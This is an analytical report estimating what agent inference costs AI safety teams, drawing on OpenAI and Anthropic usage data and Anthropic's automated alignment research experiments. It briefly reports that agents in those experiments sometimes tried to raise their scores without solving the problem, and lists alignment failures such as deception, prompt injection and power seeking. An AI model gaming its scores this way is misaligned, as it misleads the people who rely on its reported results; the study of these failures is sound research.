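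The percentages in the dispute are shares of all compute, but a team's agents use only the part that goes to internal inference. The size of that part isn't public because Anthropic's accounts combine it with training and research.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a company has 100 units of R&D compute and uses 70 to train its next main models, 20 for research teams' experiments and 10 to run agents for its researchers. The training runs serve the whole company, so the research teams share only the other 30 units. If the company divides those equally among 1,000 researchers, a team of ten gets 0.2 units for experiments and 0.1 for agents.

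That adds up to 0.3% of R&D compute, the same as Shah's estimate, even though the team has received its full 1% headcount share of everything the company divides. An equal split in this example is 0.3%, so 3% is ten times that. A team that spent its whole 3% on agents would use 30% of the company's agent inference.

Even a team with 0.1% of all compute might have as many agents as any other researchers.

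Inference is also easier to divide by headcount than training. Each researcher can direct only so many agents, so demand for agents grows roughly with the number of people, although one person may run many more than another. A training run can grow tenfold without anyone joining the team. A percentage of total compute combines inference and training, and it changes whenever the company decides to train a larger model.

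### Why the percentage should fall over time

The number of researchers has changed since Greenblatt assumed 1,000. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees of all kinds on 30 September 2026. Financial Express reports that its headcount had grown by about 170% in a year, so it would have had a little under 2,000 employees a year earlier. Over that year, a team of ten would have gone from about 0.5% of the workforce to about 0.2%.

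Anthropic spent 4.8 times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter as it had a year earlier, while its headcount grew to 2.7 times its earlier size. Spending per employee rose by about 80%, from roughly $1.0 million a quarter to $1.9 million. Some of the increase came from higher prices for short-term capacity. Josh You estimates the longer-term trend at fourfold growth a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

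If a team of ten had kept 1% of Anthropic's total compute over that year, its budget would have risen from about $20 million a quarter to $99 million, and the same ten people would have had to find a use for almost five times as much. If compute had instead been split equally among employees, the team's share of the total would have fallen by more than half, but its budget would still have risen by 80%.

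The team's share of the company's compute could easily fall faster than the headcount. If most of the additional compute goes into larger training runs, compute per researcher grows more slowly than the company's total. The team would use more compute if each person could manage more agents or if safety experiments got larger, but its use would have to triple or quadruple every year to remain a constant percentage of the total.

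The estimates from early 2025 therefore need a new headcount. If 2,000 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are researchers, which is only a guess, a team of ten would be 0.5% of them. The values of *m* proposed in the dispute would then give the team 1.5%, 0.5% or 0.15% of R&D compute. With R&D compute at $12 billion to $26 billion a year, an equal split would give each researcher $6 million to $13 million a year. Greenblatt's multiplier would raise this to $18 million to $39 million, and Shah's would lower it to $1.8 million to $3.9 million.

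Most of that money would still go to training and experiments. If agents use a tenth of R&D compute, as in the invented example, an equal split gives each researcher between $0.6 million and $1.3 million of agent inference a year, at the company's cost. Shah's multiplier would reduce this to between $180,000 and $390,000. These amounts depend heavily on the guessed tenth, so measured spending per researcher is a better starting point.

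## Measured agent use per researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published data in September 2026 on how much their staff use agents. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the research organisation's agents worked about three hours for every hour a person worked. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once. Neither company reports its safety teams' agent use separately, and a safety team could get more or less than researchers in general.

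### What OpenAI measured

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 6 September 2026) ranks OpenAI's researchers by how much they use coding agents. At API prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of running time for each eight-hour workday of human labour, which is 3.1 × 8 = 24.8 agent-hours per researcher per workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same conversion and notes that the total includes agents working in parallel and the subagents they start. A researcher could reach about that total by running three agents during office hours, one agent all day and night, or 25 subagents for one hour.

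The figure of 24.8 agent-hours is a mean, and a few heavy users probably account for much of it, since the researcher at the 90th percentile spends almost twelve times as much as the median researcher. The median researcher probably gets fewer hours than the mean.

OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. It says its data cover most but not all agent use, because the tools change quickly.

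Researchers had only recently started using agents this much. Until June, the research organisation's agents worked fewer hours in total than its people. Willison (2026), a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison, describes OpenAI's chart of median daily spending. Spending stayed near zero through February, reached about $50 in April and $150 in June, and was still near that level in early July before climbing to roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff gained access in late July to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, spending roughly quadrupled even though OpenAI was tightening its security restrictions in the same weeks.

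Growth looks even faster in tokens. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median active user in research produced 56 times as many output tokens in June as in November 2025, compared with 32 times as many in customer support, 27 in engineering and 13 in legal. If spending rose in proportion, the $150 a day in June implies less than $3 a day in November. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* later put the increase for a typical research employee at 124-fold since December.

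In the June data, among all OpenAI staff who used Codex, the company's coding agent, on a given day, those at the 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent *turns*. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a request and replying to it. Sixty hours equals seven or eight agents working through an eight-hour day. Two months later, the average for the whole research organisation was about 40% of the 60-hour figure.

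### The average cost of an agent-hour

OpenAI hasn't published its researchers' mean spending, but the two percentiles set a minimum. A tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day, the next 40% use at least $600, and the rest might use nothing:

mean spending ≥ 0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940 a day

Dividing $940 by 24.8 agent-hours gives at least $38 per agent-hour.

The true mean is probably much higher, because this calculation assumes that nobody in the top tenth spends more than $7,000 and that half the organisation spends nothing. If spending instead follows a lognormal distribution, which is common when a few people account for much of a total, the same percentiles imply a mean of about $3,800 a day, or about $150 per agent-hour. OpenAI has published nothing that confirms this distribution.

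The minimum could also be too high, because it holds only if the percentiles cover all researchers. OpenAI writes of the "90th percentile user", so it may have ranked only the people who use agents. If the ranking left out a fifth of the organisation, the mean could be as low as $752 a day and the cost as low as $30 per agent-hour. The $7,000 may also be more recent than the median and the running time, which are for mid-August, because OpenAI describes it as what the heavy user "now" spends. Spending was rising fast, so the mid-August figure may have been lower.

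Because OpenAI's data have gaps, the estimated cost of $38 per agent-hour could be too high or too low. It is too high if the running-time data omit more sessions than the spending data, and too low if they omit fewer. If both omit the same sessions, complete data would barely change the estimate.

The average includes managers and infrastructure staff, which makes it less useful for estimating what a safety team would use. A team made up mostly of people who spend the day writing code and launching experiments might use more than the average, because managers probably run fewer agents than they do.

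Even $38 per agent-hour is eleven times the $3.40 in the first section's base case, and well above the roughly $4 and $22 that agent-hours cost in Anthropic's automated alignment experiments. OpenAI's researchers may use more expensive models, give their agents longer transcripts to read, or let them reason for longer.

The difference could also come from how OpenAI counts hours. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an agent-workday as eight hours of continuous AI work. If OpenAI excludes the time an agent spends waiting for an experiment, its agent-hours contain more work than the ones defined here, which include waiting. An agent that works for 15 minutes and waits for 45 would then count as a quarter of an agent-hour. At $38 per hour of work, it would cost $9.50 per hour of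 clock time. The average researcher's agents would also run for more than 24.8 clock hours.

### The rise in spending by October

OpenAI updated the figures in November. In October, the median researcher spent $2,400 a day and the 90th-percentile researcher spent $23,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives $1,500 and $11,000 for September. Running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays (45.6 agent-hours) per researcher per day, according to the iXBT article.

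The table gives the minimum mean for each month, calculated as before and assuming that the 5.7 agent-workdays are an October average.

| Month (2026) | Median per day | 90th percentile per day | Minimum mean per day | Agent-hours per researcher per workday | Minimum cost per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | $600 | $7,000 | $940 | 24.8 | $38 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | $1,700 | not available | not available |
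| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | $3,260 | 45.6 | $71 |

Between mid-August and October, minimum mean spending grew to three and a half times its earlier level, while agent-hours nearly doubled. If OpenAI counted both the same way each time, an hour of agent work became much more expensive. At these minimum costs, a team with a fixed budget of $1,000 would get 26 agent-hours in August but only 14 in October.

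At API prices, the minimum daily means add up to $235,000 per researcher over a year of 250 workdays at the August rate, and $815,000 at the October rate. If serving costs 15% of the API price, as Anthropic's accounts suggest for its paying customers, OpenAI would pay about $35,000 and $122,000. Both are well below the $0.6 million to $1.3 million per researcher implied by the guess that agents use a tenth of Anthropic's R&D compute. The OpenAI amounts are minimums and concern a different company, so they don't rule out the guess, but they suggest it was too high for OpenAI in August.

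OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would trade for three months of access to frontier coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount, which is four people on a team of ten. If the remaining six people with agents are as productive as ten without, agents raise each person's output by about two thirds.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. The company polled 130 people on its research teams in March. *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the real effect was somewhat smaller. At four times the output, a team could in theory lose three quarters of its people and still produce as much as it would without AI. OpenAI's researchers may have been less willing to give up colleagues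 because losing them also means losing their knowledge and judgment. Nobody in either survey had to give anything up, but a safety team with similar preferences might accept fewer accelerators for its experiments in return for generous access to agents.

### How many agents one researcher can direct

Agents still need a lot of help from people. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at research tasks and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Over about six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

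The time people spend helping limits how many agents they can use. If a researcher does nothing but direct agents, the limit is roughly

agents at once = agent time per task / human time per task

In a hypothetical example, an agent takes two hours to finish a task. The researcher spends 5 minutes writing instructions, 10 minutes checking the result and, in half of the cases, 15 minutes correcting the agent along the way. That averages 22.5 minutes per task, so one researcher can keep about five agents busy. Over an eight-hour day, this comes to 43 agent-hours, close to OpenAI's October average. If checking took 30 minutes instead of 10, the researcher could direct fewer than three agents. With 10-minute checks and no corrections, the limit would be eight. Slow checking can therefore limit a team's use of agents as much as a small budget does.

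Failed tasks take up time too. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. A researcher who gives agents ten of the longer tasks can expect to help with, redo or abandon six or seven of them.

The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions. They succeeded at only 35% of tasks that involved launching training runs, 29% that involved building environments for training and evaluating models, and 25% that involved writing code for serving models. A safety team that spends much of its time building evaluations would have to supervise the agents doing that work closely, but could leave many other agents to monitor its experiments.

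Subagents let researchers run more agents than they direct themselves. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at the same time, and over a tenth ran at least 16. In its September data, OpenAI counted subagents and used each person's peak for the day, so someone with four agents that each start three subagents would count as running 16 while giving instructions to only four. For the heaviest users, $7,000 at $38 per agent-hour would buy 184 agent-hours, or 23 agents for a full working day. Few people could direct that many one by one, so these users probably rely on subagents, leave agents running overnight, or pay far more than $38 an hour.

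Better models should raise the limit. Anthropic wrote in June that its staff had been correcting, redirecting and taking over from Claude less and less for a year. In May, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI's success rates are much lower, but the two companies classify tasks differently, and each measures whatever work its staff choose to delegate. Both also use AI to judge success.

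Even if agents need fewer corrections, people still have to check their work. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Safety researchers may need to check especially carefully, because a mistake in an evaluation could make a dangerous model look safe.

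### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Anthropic counts agents instead of hours. On 17 September, it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways to track how much AI contributes to its own development. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000.

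If Anthropic's headcount grew steadily over the year to the 5,300 it reached at the end of September, the company had about 4,700 employees in mid-August, or 6.4 agents per employee. The table converts this into agent-hours. The second row divides the agents among researchers only, using the earlier guess that researchers make up about 38% of the staff.

| Divided among | Agents per person | Agent-hours per day if all run for 24 hours | Agent-hours per day if all run for 8 hours |
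|---|---|---|---|
| All employees (about 4,700) | 6.4 | 153 | 51 |
| Researchers only (about 1,800) | 17 | 400 | 133 |

Even the lowest result for Anthropic, 51, is about twice OpenAI's 24.8. Anthropic's staff may use more agents, but the two companies also count different things. Anthropic's count includes engineering work, while OpenAI's covers only its research organisation. Some of Anthropic's agents may also not belong to any particular person. For example, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code, which could add many agents to the count without giving researchers any more help.

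The agents don't seem to spend most of their time idle. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If 30,000 agents ran for the whole month, they averaged at least 45 decisions an hour each, or one every 80 seconds. The first section's base case assumes a similar rate, about one step every hundred seconds.

Many of the jobs may be very short, however. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for review, according to Raj, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says this is one or two in every thousand. The total would then be 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week. Since 30,000 agents running continuously provide about 5 million agent-hours a week, the average transcript would cover only three to six minutes. Unless the monitoring system splits long sessions into pieces, the transcripts look more like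 the work of subagents and automated checks than long research sessions.

The count could also be too low, because it leaves out agents on Anthropic's other platforms. Still, OpenAI's figure of 24.8 agent-hours is a better guide to one researcher's use, because OpenAI measured running time and compared it with the working time of a defined group of people.

The figure of 30,000 agents provides a check on the guess that agents use a tenth of Anthropic's R&D compute. Running continuously, they would provide about 263 million agent-hours a year. At an API price of $38 per agent-hour and a serving cost of 15% of that price, they would cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion, or between 6% and 12% of its R&D compute, depending on which of the earlier spending estimates is right. At $3.40 per agent-hour, they would cost $134 million, or about 1% at most. A tenth is therefore plausible if Anthropic's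 agents cost as much per hour as OpenAI's, but far too high if their hourly cost is close to the base case.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a newer count by late November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, said on 5 November that the company would share its own analysis of its progress "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

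### Safety staff within the totals

OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, as the company hired people and existing staff moved into the area. This figure measures weeks of human work, not agent use. If the new safety researchers received agents on the same terms as everyone else, inference use for safety work would have grown much faster than 77%, because use per researcher was also growing quickly.

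Anthropic reported that safety work received about 6% of its compute for AI R&D and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July, and called these estimates conservative. Raj and Business Today describe this as compute for safety work, while Ghaffary describes it as compute for safety monitoring. If much of it went to monitoring, safety researchers had less available to them.

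These shares can be used to estimate *m*, a team's share of compute divided by its share of headcount. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March, when the company probably had about 3,100 employees. If 38% of those employees were researchers, safety staff made up about 10% of researchers. *m* would then be about 0.6 based on safety's 6% share of all R&D compute, and about 1.2 based on its 12% share of the AI-driven part. Anthropic says Glass.ai's count is too low. If the true number is 200, the ratios would fall to about 0.35 and 0.7.

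All four values fall between Shah's 0.3 and slightly above an equal split, well below Greenblatt's 3. Safety staff at Anthropic seem to get a larger share of compute for AI-driven research than of research compute overall. This fits Shah's point that safety teams don't do compute-heavy capabilities work, and suggests that a safety team's share of agents may be closer to its share of headcount than its share of experiment compute is. However, compute for AI-driven research may include the experiments that agents launch as well as the inference that runs them. A safety team at a less careful company might get less.

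## What Anthropic's automated alignment experiments cost

OpenAI's figure of at least $38 per agent-hour is an average over every kind of research the company does. Anthropic has published costs for agents that did alignment research for days at a time with little human help, which is closer to a safety team's work. In an April 2026 experiment, an agent-hour cost about $22, including the cost of training the models that the agents studied. In an August experiment, it cost about $4, excluding training. In both experiments a program could score every attempt, so the figures apply to only part of a safety team's work.

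Anthropic calls such an agent an *automated alignment researcher* (AAR). Jan Leike, who planned to build one when he led OpenAI's Superalignment team, co-wrote the April study at Anthropic.

### The April experiment

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents a problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are, and researchers can study this now by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels training examples, getting many of them wrong, and the strong model trains on these labels. At worst, the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, but with a good method it would perform as well as if every label had been correct.

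The models had to judge which of two chat responses was better. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Both are open-weight models. Wen and colleagues measured success as the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

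The best possible score is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible score is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has a PGR of 0.23, and one that is right 79.4% of the time has a PGR of 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. They then started nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own isolated computing environment. The agents came up with methods, wrote the code, trained models and sent the predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. They also shared findings and code with each other. After five days, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97.

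The nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours over five days, about three quarters of the 1,080 hours they would have worked if they had run continuously. The run cost roughly $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes this cost as "tokens and model training expenses", without separating the two.

The human work probably cost about as much as the agents' work. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours. At the $150 an hour Anthropic paid outside researchers in the August study, that comes to $16,800 before compute. The agents got a far better result for similar money, though they also had seven times as many hours.

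The $18,000 covers only one successful run. A team repeating the project would have other expenses, which the cost per agent-hour leaves out. Wen and colleagues ran a second group of nine agents without giving each a different starting direction. Those agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human PGR, which was still well short of 0.97. There were also many development runs, and people put substantial effort into making the task hard to cheat on.

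### How far the April result carries over

The experiment was cheap partly because the models were small. Training the student took less than two hours each time, so an agent could test an idea and start on another the same day. A safety team that studies its company's best model would pay much more for each test.

The methods also worked less well on other tasks. When the researchers applied the agents' best method to other tasks, its PGR was 0.94 on checking answers to maths problems and 0.47 on checking computer code, still twice what the best human-tuned method achieved on code. The second method they tried reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

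Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* treats this result as the study's major caveat, though it came from a single attempt. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they asked the model for its preferences in too simple a way. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report its PGR as 0.78, so the best method may never have been tested at this scale. The cost of finding a method that improves a production model is still unknown.

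Agents in both the April and August studies sometimes tried to raise their scores without solving the problem, so a team also has to pay for monitoring and human checks.

### The August experiment

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, the agents had the more practical job of training a model out of a known bad behaviour, such as lying under pressure, without making it less capable. The study covers ten of these behaviours, called alignment failures, and the agents worked on one at a time.

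For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours developing training methods for a small open-weight model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted the code to a monitoring agent. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, an Nvidia accelerator. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent started again. The agents couldn't use a stronger model to write the training data, so any improvement had to come from the method.

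The score is the share of the *safety gap* that a method closes on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark it is

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 60% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combine the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. Any benchmark with no improvement reduces the total to zero.

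The table gives the best result for each failure among methods that passed a check on general capabilities.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows is false when pressured | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 151 | 79% |
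| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
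| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 221 | 26% |

These attempts add up to 1,660, though the paper's text gives 1,601. More attempts did not reliably lead to more improvement, since sycophancy improved the least despite having the most attempts, and reward hacking improved the most with the fewest.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model even on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about, and the methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the capability check was lenient and would catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them.

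### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal for one of them. Chen's team then carried out the proposals and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

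The contest was very uneven, because the agents could see a score and revise their ideas around 150 times for each failure, while the humans couldn't. Chen and colleagues point out that with that many noisy scores, the highest is partly luck. They think the result supports dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find.

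On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. The averages differ much more. The agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while six human ideas closed an average of 20%. But the 85% counts only the best method from each run, while the 20% includes weak human ideas as well as good ones.

The humans might have closed much of that difference if they had been able to run their ideas and try again. Researchers at a frontier company might also do better than the people in the study, since they have more time and resources. But the agents' search cost only $128, for five agents working 6.4 hours at $4 an hour each, while a single human idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200.

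### What the training runs cost

Chen and colleagues say that an agent costs roughly $4 per hour in API inference, compared with the $150 per hour they paid human researchers. The $4 doesn't include the accelerators that trained the models. They give no dollar cost for those, but it can be estimated from the limits they set.

Training 1,601 methods for half an hour each would take about 800 H200-hours, which would cost $2,400 at the $3 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier. The cost could be lower. *Low-Cost Autoresearch with HPC-AI.COM*, a cloud vendor's demonstration by Li, reports a cost of about $1.60 for an hour and a half on an H200. At that rate, the 800 hours would cost about $850.

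Five agents working for 48 hours provide 240 agent-hours, which cost $960 at $4 each. Inference for all ten failures would cost at most $9,600. Training would add about $1 to each agent-hour at $3 per accelerator-hour, or $3 if every agent kept an H200 to itself for the whole run. The full cost would be $5 to $7 per agent-hour, plus the cost of scoring the models. At $5, a complete run on one failure costs $1,200, the same as one idea that takes a person eight hours.

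As in April, the main runs were only part of the research. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human proposal with 30 in which the agents chose their own research direction. The two groups performed about equally well. If all 60 runs had five agents and lasted 48 hours, this comparison cost about $58,000 in inference, six times as much as the ten runs in the table.

Training larger models costs far more. Chen and colleagues also ran twelve agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another twelve on one with 72 billion. Each agent had eight H100s, an older Nvidia accelerator. At $3 an hour each, these cost $24 per agent-hour. If inference again cost $4 per agent-hour, the total was $28, and each week-long run of twelve agents cost about $56,000. The agents' own inference would have been a seventh of that.

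### Why the estimates differ

The estimates from Anthropic's two experiments and OpenAI's data measure different things:

| Source | Cost per agent-hour | Model running the agents | Includes training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | $4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | No |
| Anthropic, April | $22 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| OpenAI, mid-August | $38 or more | Not disclosed | No |

Training compute probably explains most of the difference between $4 and $22 an hour. If the April agents also used about $4 of inference an hour, the remaining $18 would pay for six accelerators per agent at $3 an hour. This is plausible because some of their methods required training many copies of the student and combining the predictions. One of the best methods used 16 copies, so at up to two hours per copy, a single test could take 32 accelerator-hours and cost $96.

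It can't explain why OpenAI's figure is at least nine times the $4, since both cover only inference. Part of the difference may come from the model used. If OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-6 Astra, as Willison guesses, each token may well have cost more than on Opus 4.8. Among Anthropic's models, the first section's base-case hour costs about twice as much on Claude Fable 5.1 as on Opus 5.5.

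The time agents spend waiting could matter just as much. The August agents tried about 160 methods per failure, so if a run lasted 48 hours, each of the five agents finished a method about every 90 minutes. Training took 30 of those minutes, and scoring took some of the rest. If an agent costs $4 per hour of clock time and spends half that time waiting, it costs $8 per hour of work. OpenAI may count only the hours its agents work, in which case $8 is the fairer number to compare with $38.

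The August agents also kept their transcripts short by starting a new session for every method and carrying over what they had learned in a memory file, so they didn't have to reread days of earlier work. By the formula in the first section, an agent that works on the base case for three hours costs about $5.40 an hour at Opus 5.5 prices if it stays in one session, and $3.40 if it starts a new one every hour. OpenAI's researchers may often leave an agent in one long session, especially when it needs to remember a large body of code.

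These effects multiply, so a model that costs twice as much, agents that wait half the time and sessions that cost 60% more per hour would together raise $4 to about $26. Higher effort settings could account for the rest. None of these multipliers comes from OpenAI's data, but the calculation shows that both figures can be right.

Subagents are a less likely explanation because OpenAI's total includes their running time, according to eWeek, so they add hours as well as tokens and may not change the cost per hour much. It is less clear which agents the August figure covers, since agents other than the five researchers surveyed the literature and checked the code. If the $4 covers only the five researchers, inference for the whole project cost more.

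Teams budgeting for agents that do safety research can use the $4 figure to check the first section's hypothetical costs. It is close to the $3.40 base case and more than seven times the $0.53 in Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session with caching. The match with the base case is only approximate because the models and their prices differ.

### What $100,000 buys

The table shows what $100,000 buys at each cost. A project the size of April's takes 800 agent-hours, and a run the size of August's on one alignment failure takes 240. The last column assumes a team of ten whose members each use 24.8 agent-hours per workday, the average for OpenAI's research organisation in mid-August.

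| Cost per agent-hour | Agent-hours | April-sized projects | August-sized runs | Workdays of use by a team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 25,000 | 31 | 104 | 101 |
| $22 | about 4,500 | 5.7 | 19 | 18 |
| $38 | about 2,600 | 3.3 | 11 | 11 |

The same money would pay a human researcher at $150 an hour for about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work.

Only the $22 row includes training. With $100,000 for inference at $4 per agent-hour, a team could run the agents for 31 projects the size of April's, but it would also need about $450,000 of accelerator time if training again cost $18 per agent-hour. If the $100,000 had to cover both, the team could afford between five and six projects, or two at OpenAI's $38 plus $18 for training.

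Two budget requests for the same sum can cost the company different amounts, depending on how much of the money is for inference. If serving costs 15% of the API price, as Anthropic's accounts suggest, $100,000 of inference at API prices costs the company about $15,000, but it gets no such discount on the accelerators that train the models. If inference made up $4 of the April cost of $22 per agent-hour, the company's own cost would still be about $18.60.

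A team could also save money by stopping runs early. In the August study, the agents typically reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. At $4 an hour, that quarter costs about $240 in inference, and the full run costs $960. In the week-long experiment on the 72-billion-parameter model, the twelve agents found their best method 80 hours before the end, then used about $27,000 of compute, at $28 per agent-hour, without improving on it. A team that reviewed progress every day could have moved the agents to another problem, though nobody could have known in advance when to stop.

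### Which safety work these costs represent

The costs apply best to work where a program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. A safety team has a fair amount of this work, including making a model harder to jailbreak, improving a classifier that looks for dangerous requests, and finding a cheaper monitor that catches the same attacks. Agents can try hundreds of variations overnight, and the team can look at the best few in the morning.

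Someone has to create the score first, and that can cost more than the agents' inference. For the August study, people read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from every benchmark they considered. For five benchmarks, that is 250 items. At two minutes each, checking them takes more than eight hours and costs $1,250 at $150 an hour, compared with at most $960 for the agents' inference. Agents may not help much with this, since OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluation.

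A careless choice of benchmark can also waste the whole run. When Chen and colleagues had agents reduce prompt injection using only one benchmark, the best method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. The agents cost just as much per hour, but they had mostly learned to do well on one test.

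Much of a safety team's work has no such score. The team has to decide which threats matter, judge whether an experiment shows what it seems to show, and look for problems nobody has measured yet. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that AI can take over much of the technical work on evaluations and monitoring before it can meaningfully help with threat modelling (working out how an AI system could cause serious harm). Anthropic says that for the April study it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

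Some failures would be expensive to study even with a good score. Chen and colleagues expect some to appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days. If each test takes three days instead of 30 minutes, an agent running tests one at a time can complete two a week instead of more than a hundred. It would spend most of that time waiting, so its own inference might cost less than $4 an hour, but the accelerators and the inference for the model under test would cost far more.

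On open-ended problems, agents may cost the same per hour but produce results that people can't easily check. Chen and colleagues cite a warning from Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues that human judgement may miss an automated researcher's errors on such tasks. An hour of a researcher's time at $150 costs as much as about 37 agent-hours at $4 each. If the researcher has to spend an hour checking every ten hours of agent work, the total cost is $19 per agent-hour, nearly four fifths of it for the researcher's time.

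## How companies ration inference when capacity is short

Agents can cost far less than the researchers who check their work, but a company can run them only if it has spare accelerators. In spring 2026, Anthropic didn't have enough for its customers. It tightened their usage limits at busy times in March and relaxed them in May, after renting a data centre from SpaceX. Anthropic hasn't said whether it also limited staff usage. Most of the public evidence on staff limits comes from Meta and other companies that buy much of their AI from outside suppliers.

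### The shortage of spring 2026

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, according to Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a company event on 6 May that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to eightyfold, as Gergely Orosz reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers.

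At first, Anthropic rewarded customers for avoiding the busiest hours. From 13 to 28 March, most plans had double the five-hour allowance except between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). On 26 March, Anthropic also made the allowance run out faster during those hours. Weekly limits stayed the same, according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026), so a customer who moved work to the evening could still do as much as before. An Anthropic employee estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they hadn't hit before. PiunikaWeb (2026) put the share at about 2% among subscribers to Max 20x, a plan for heavy users.

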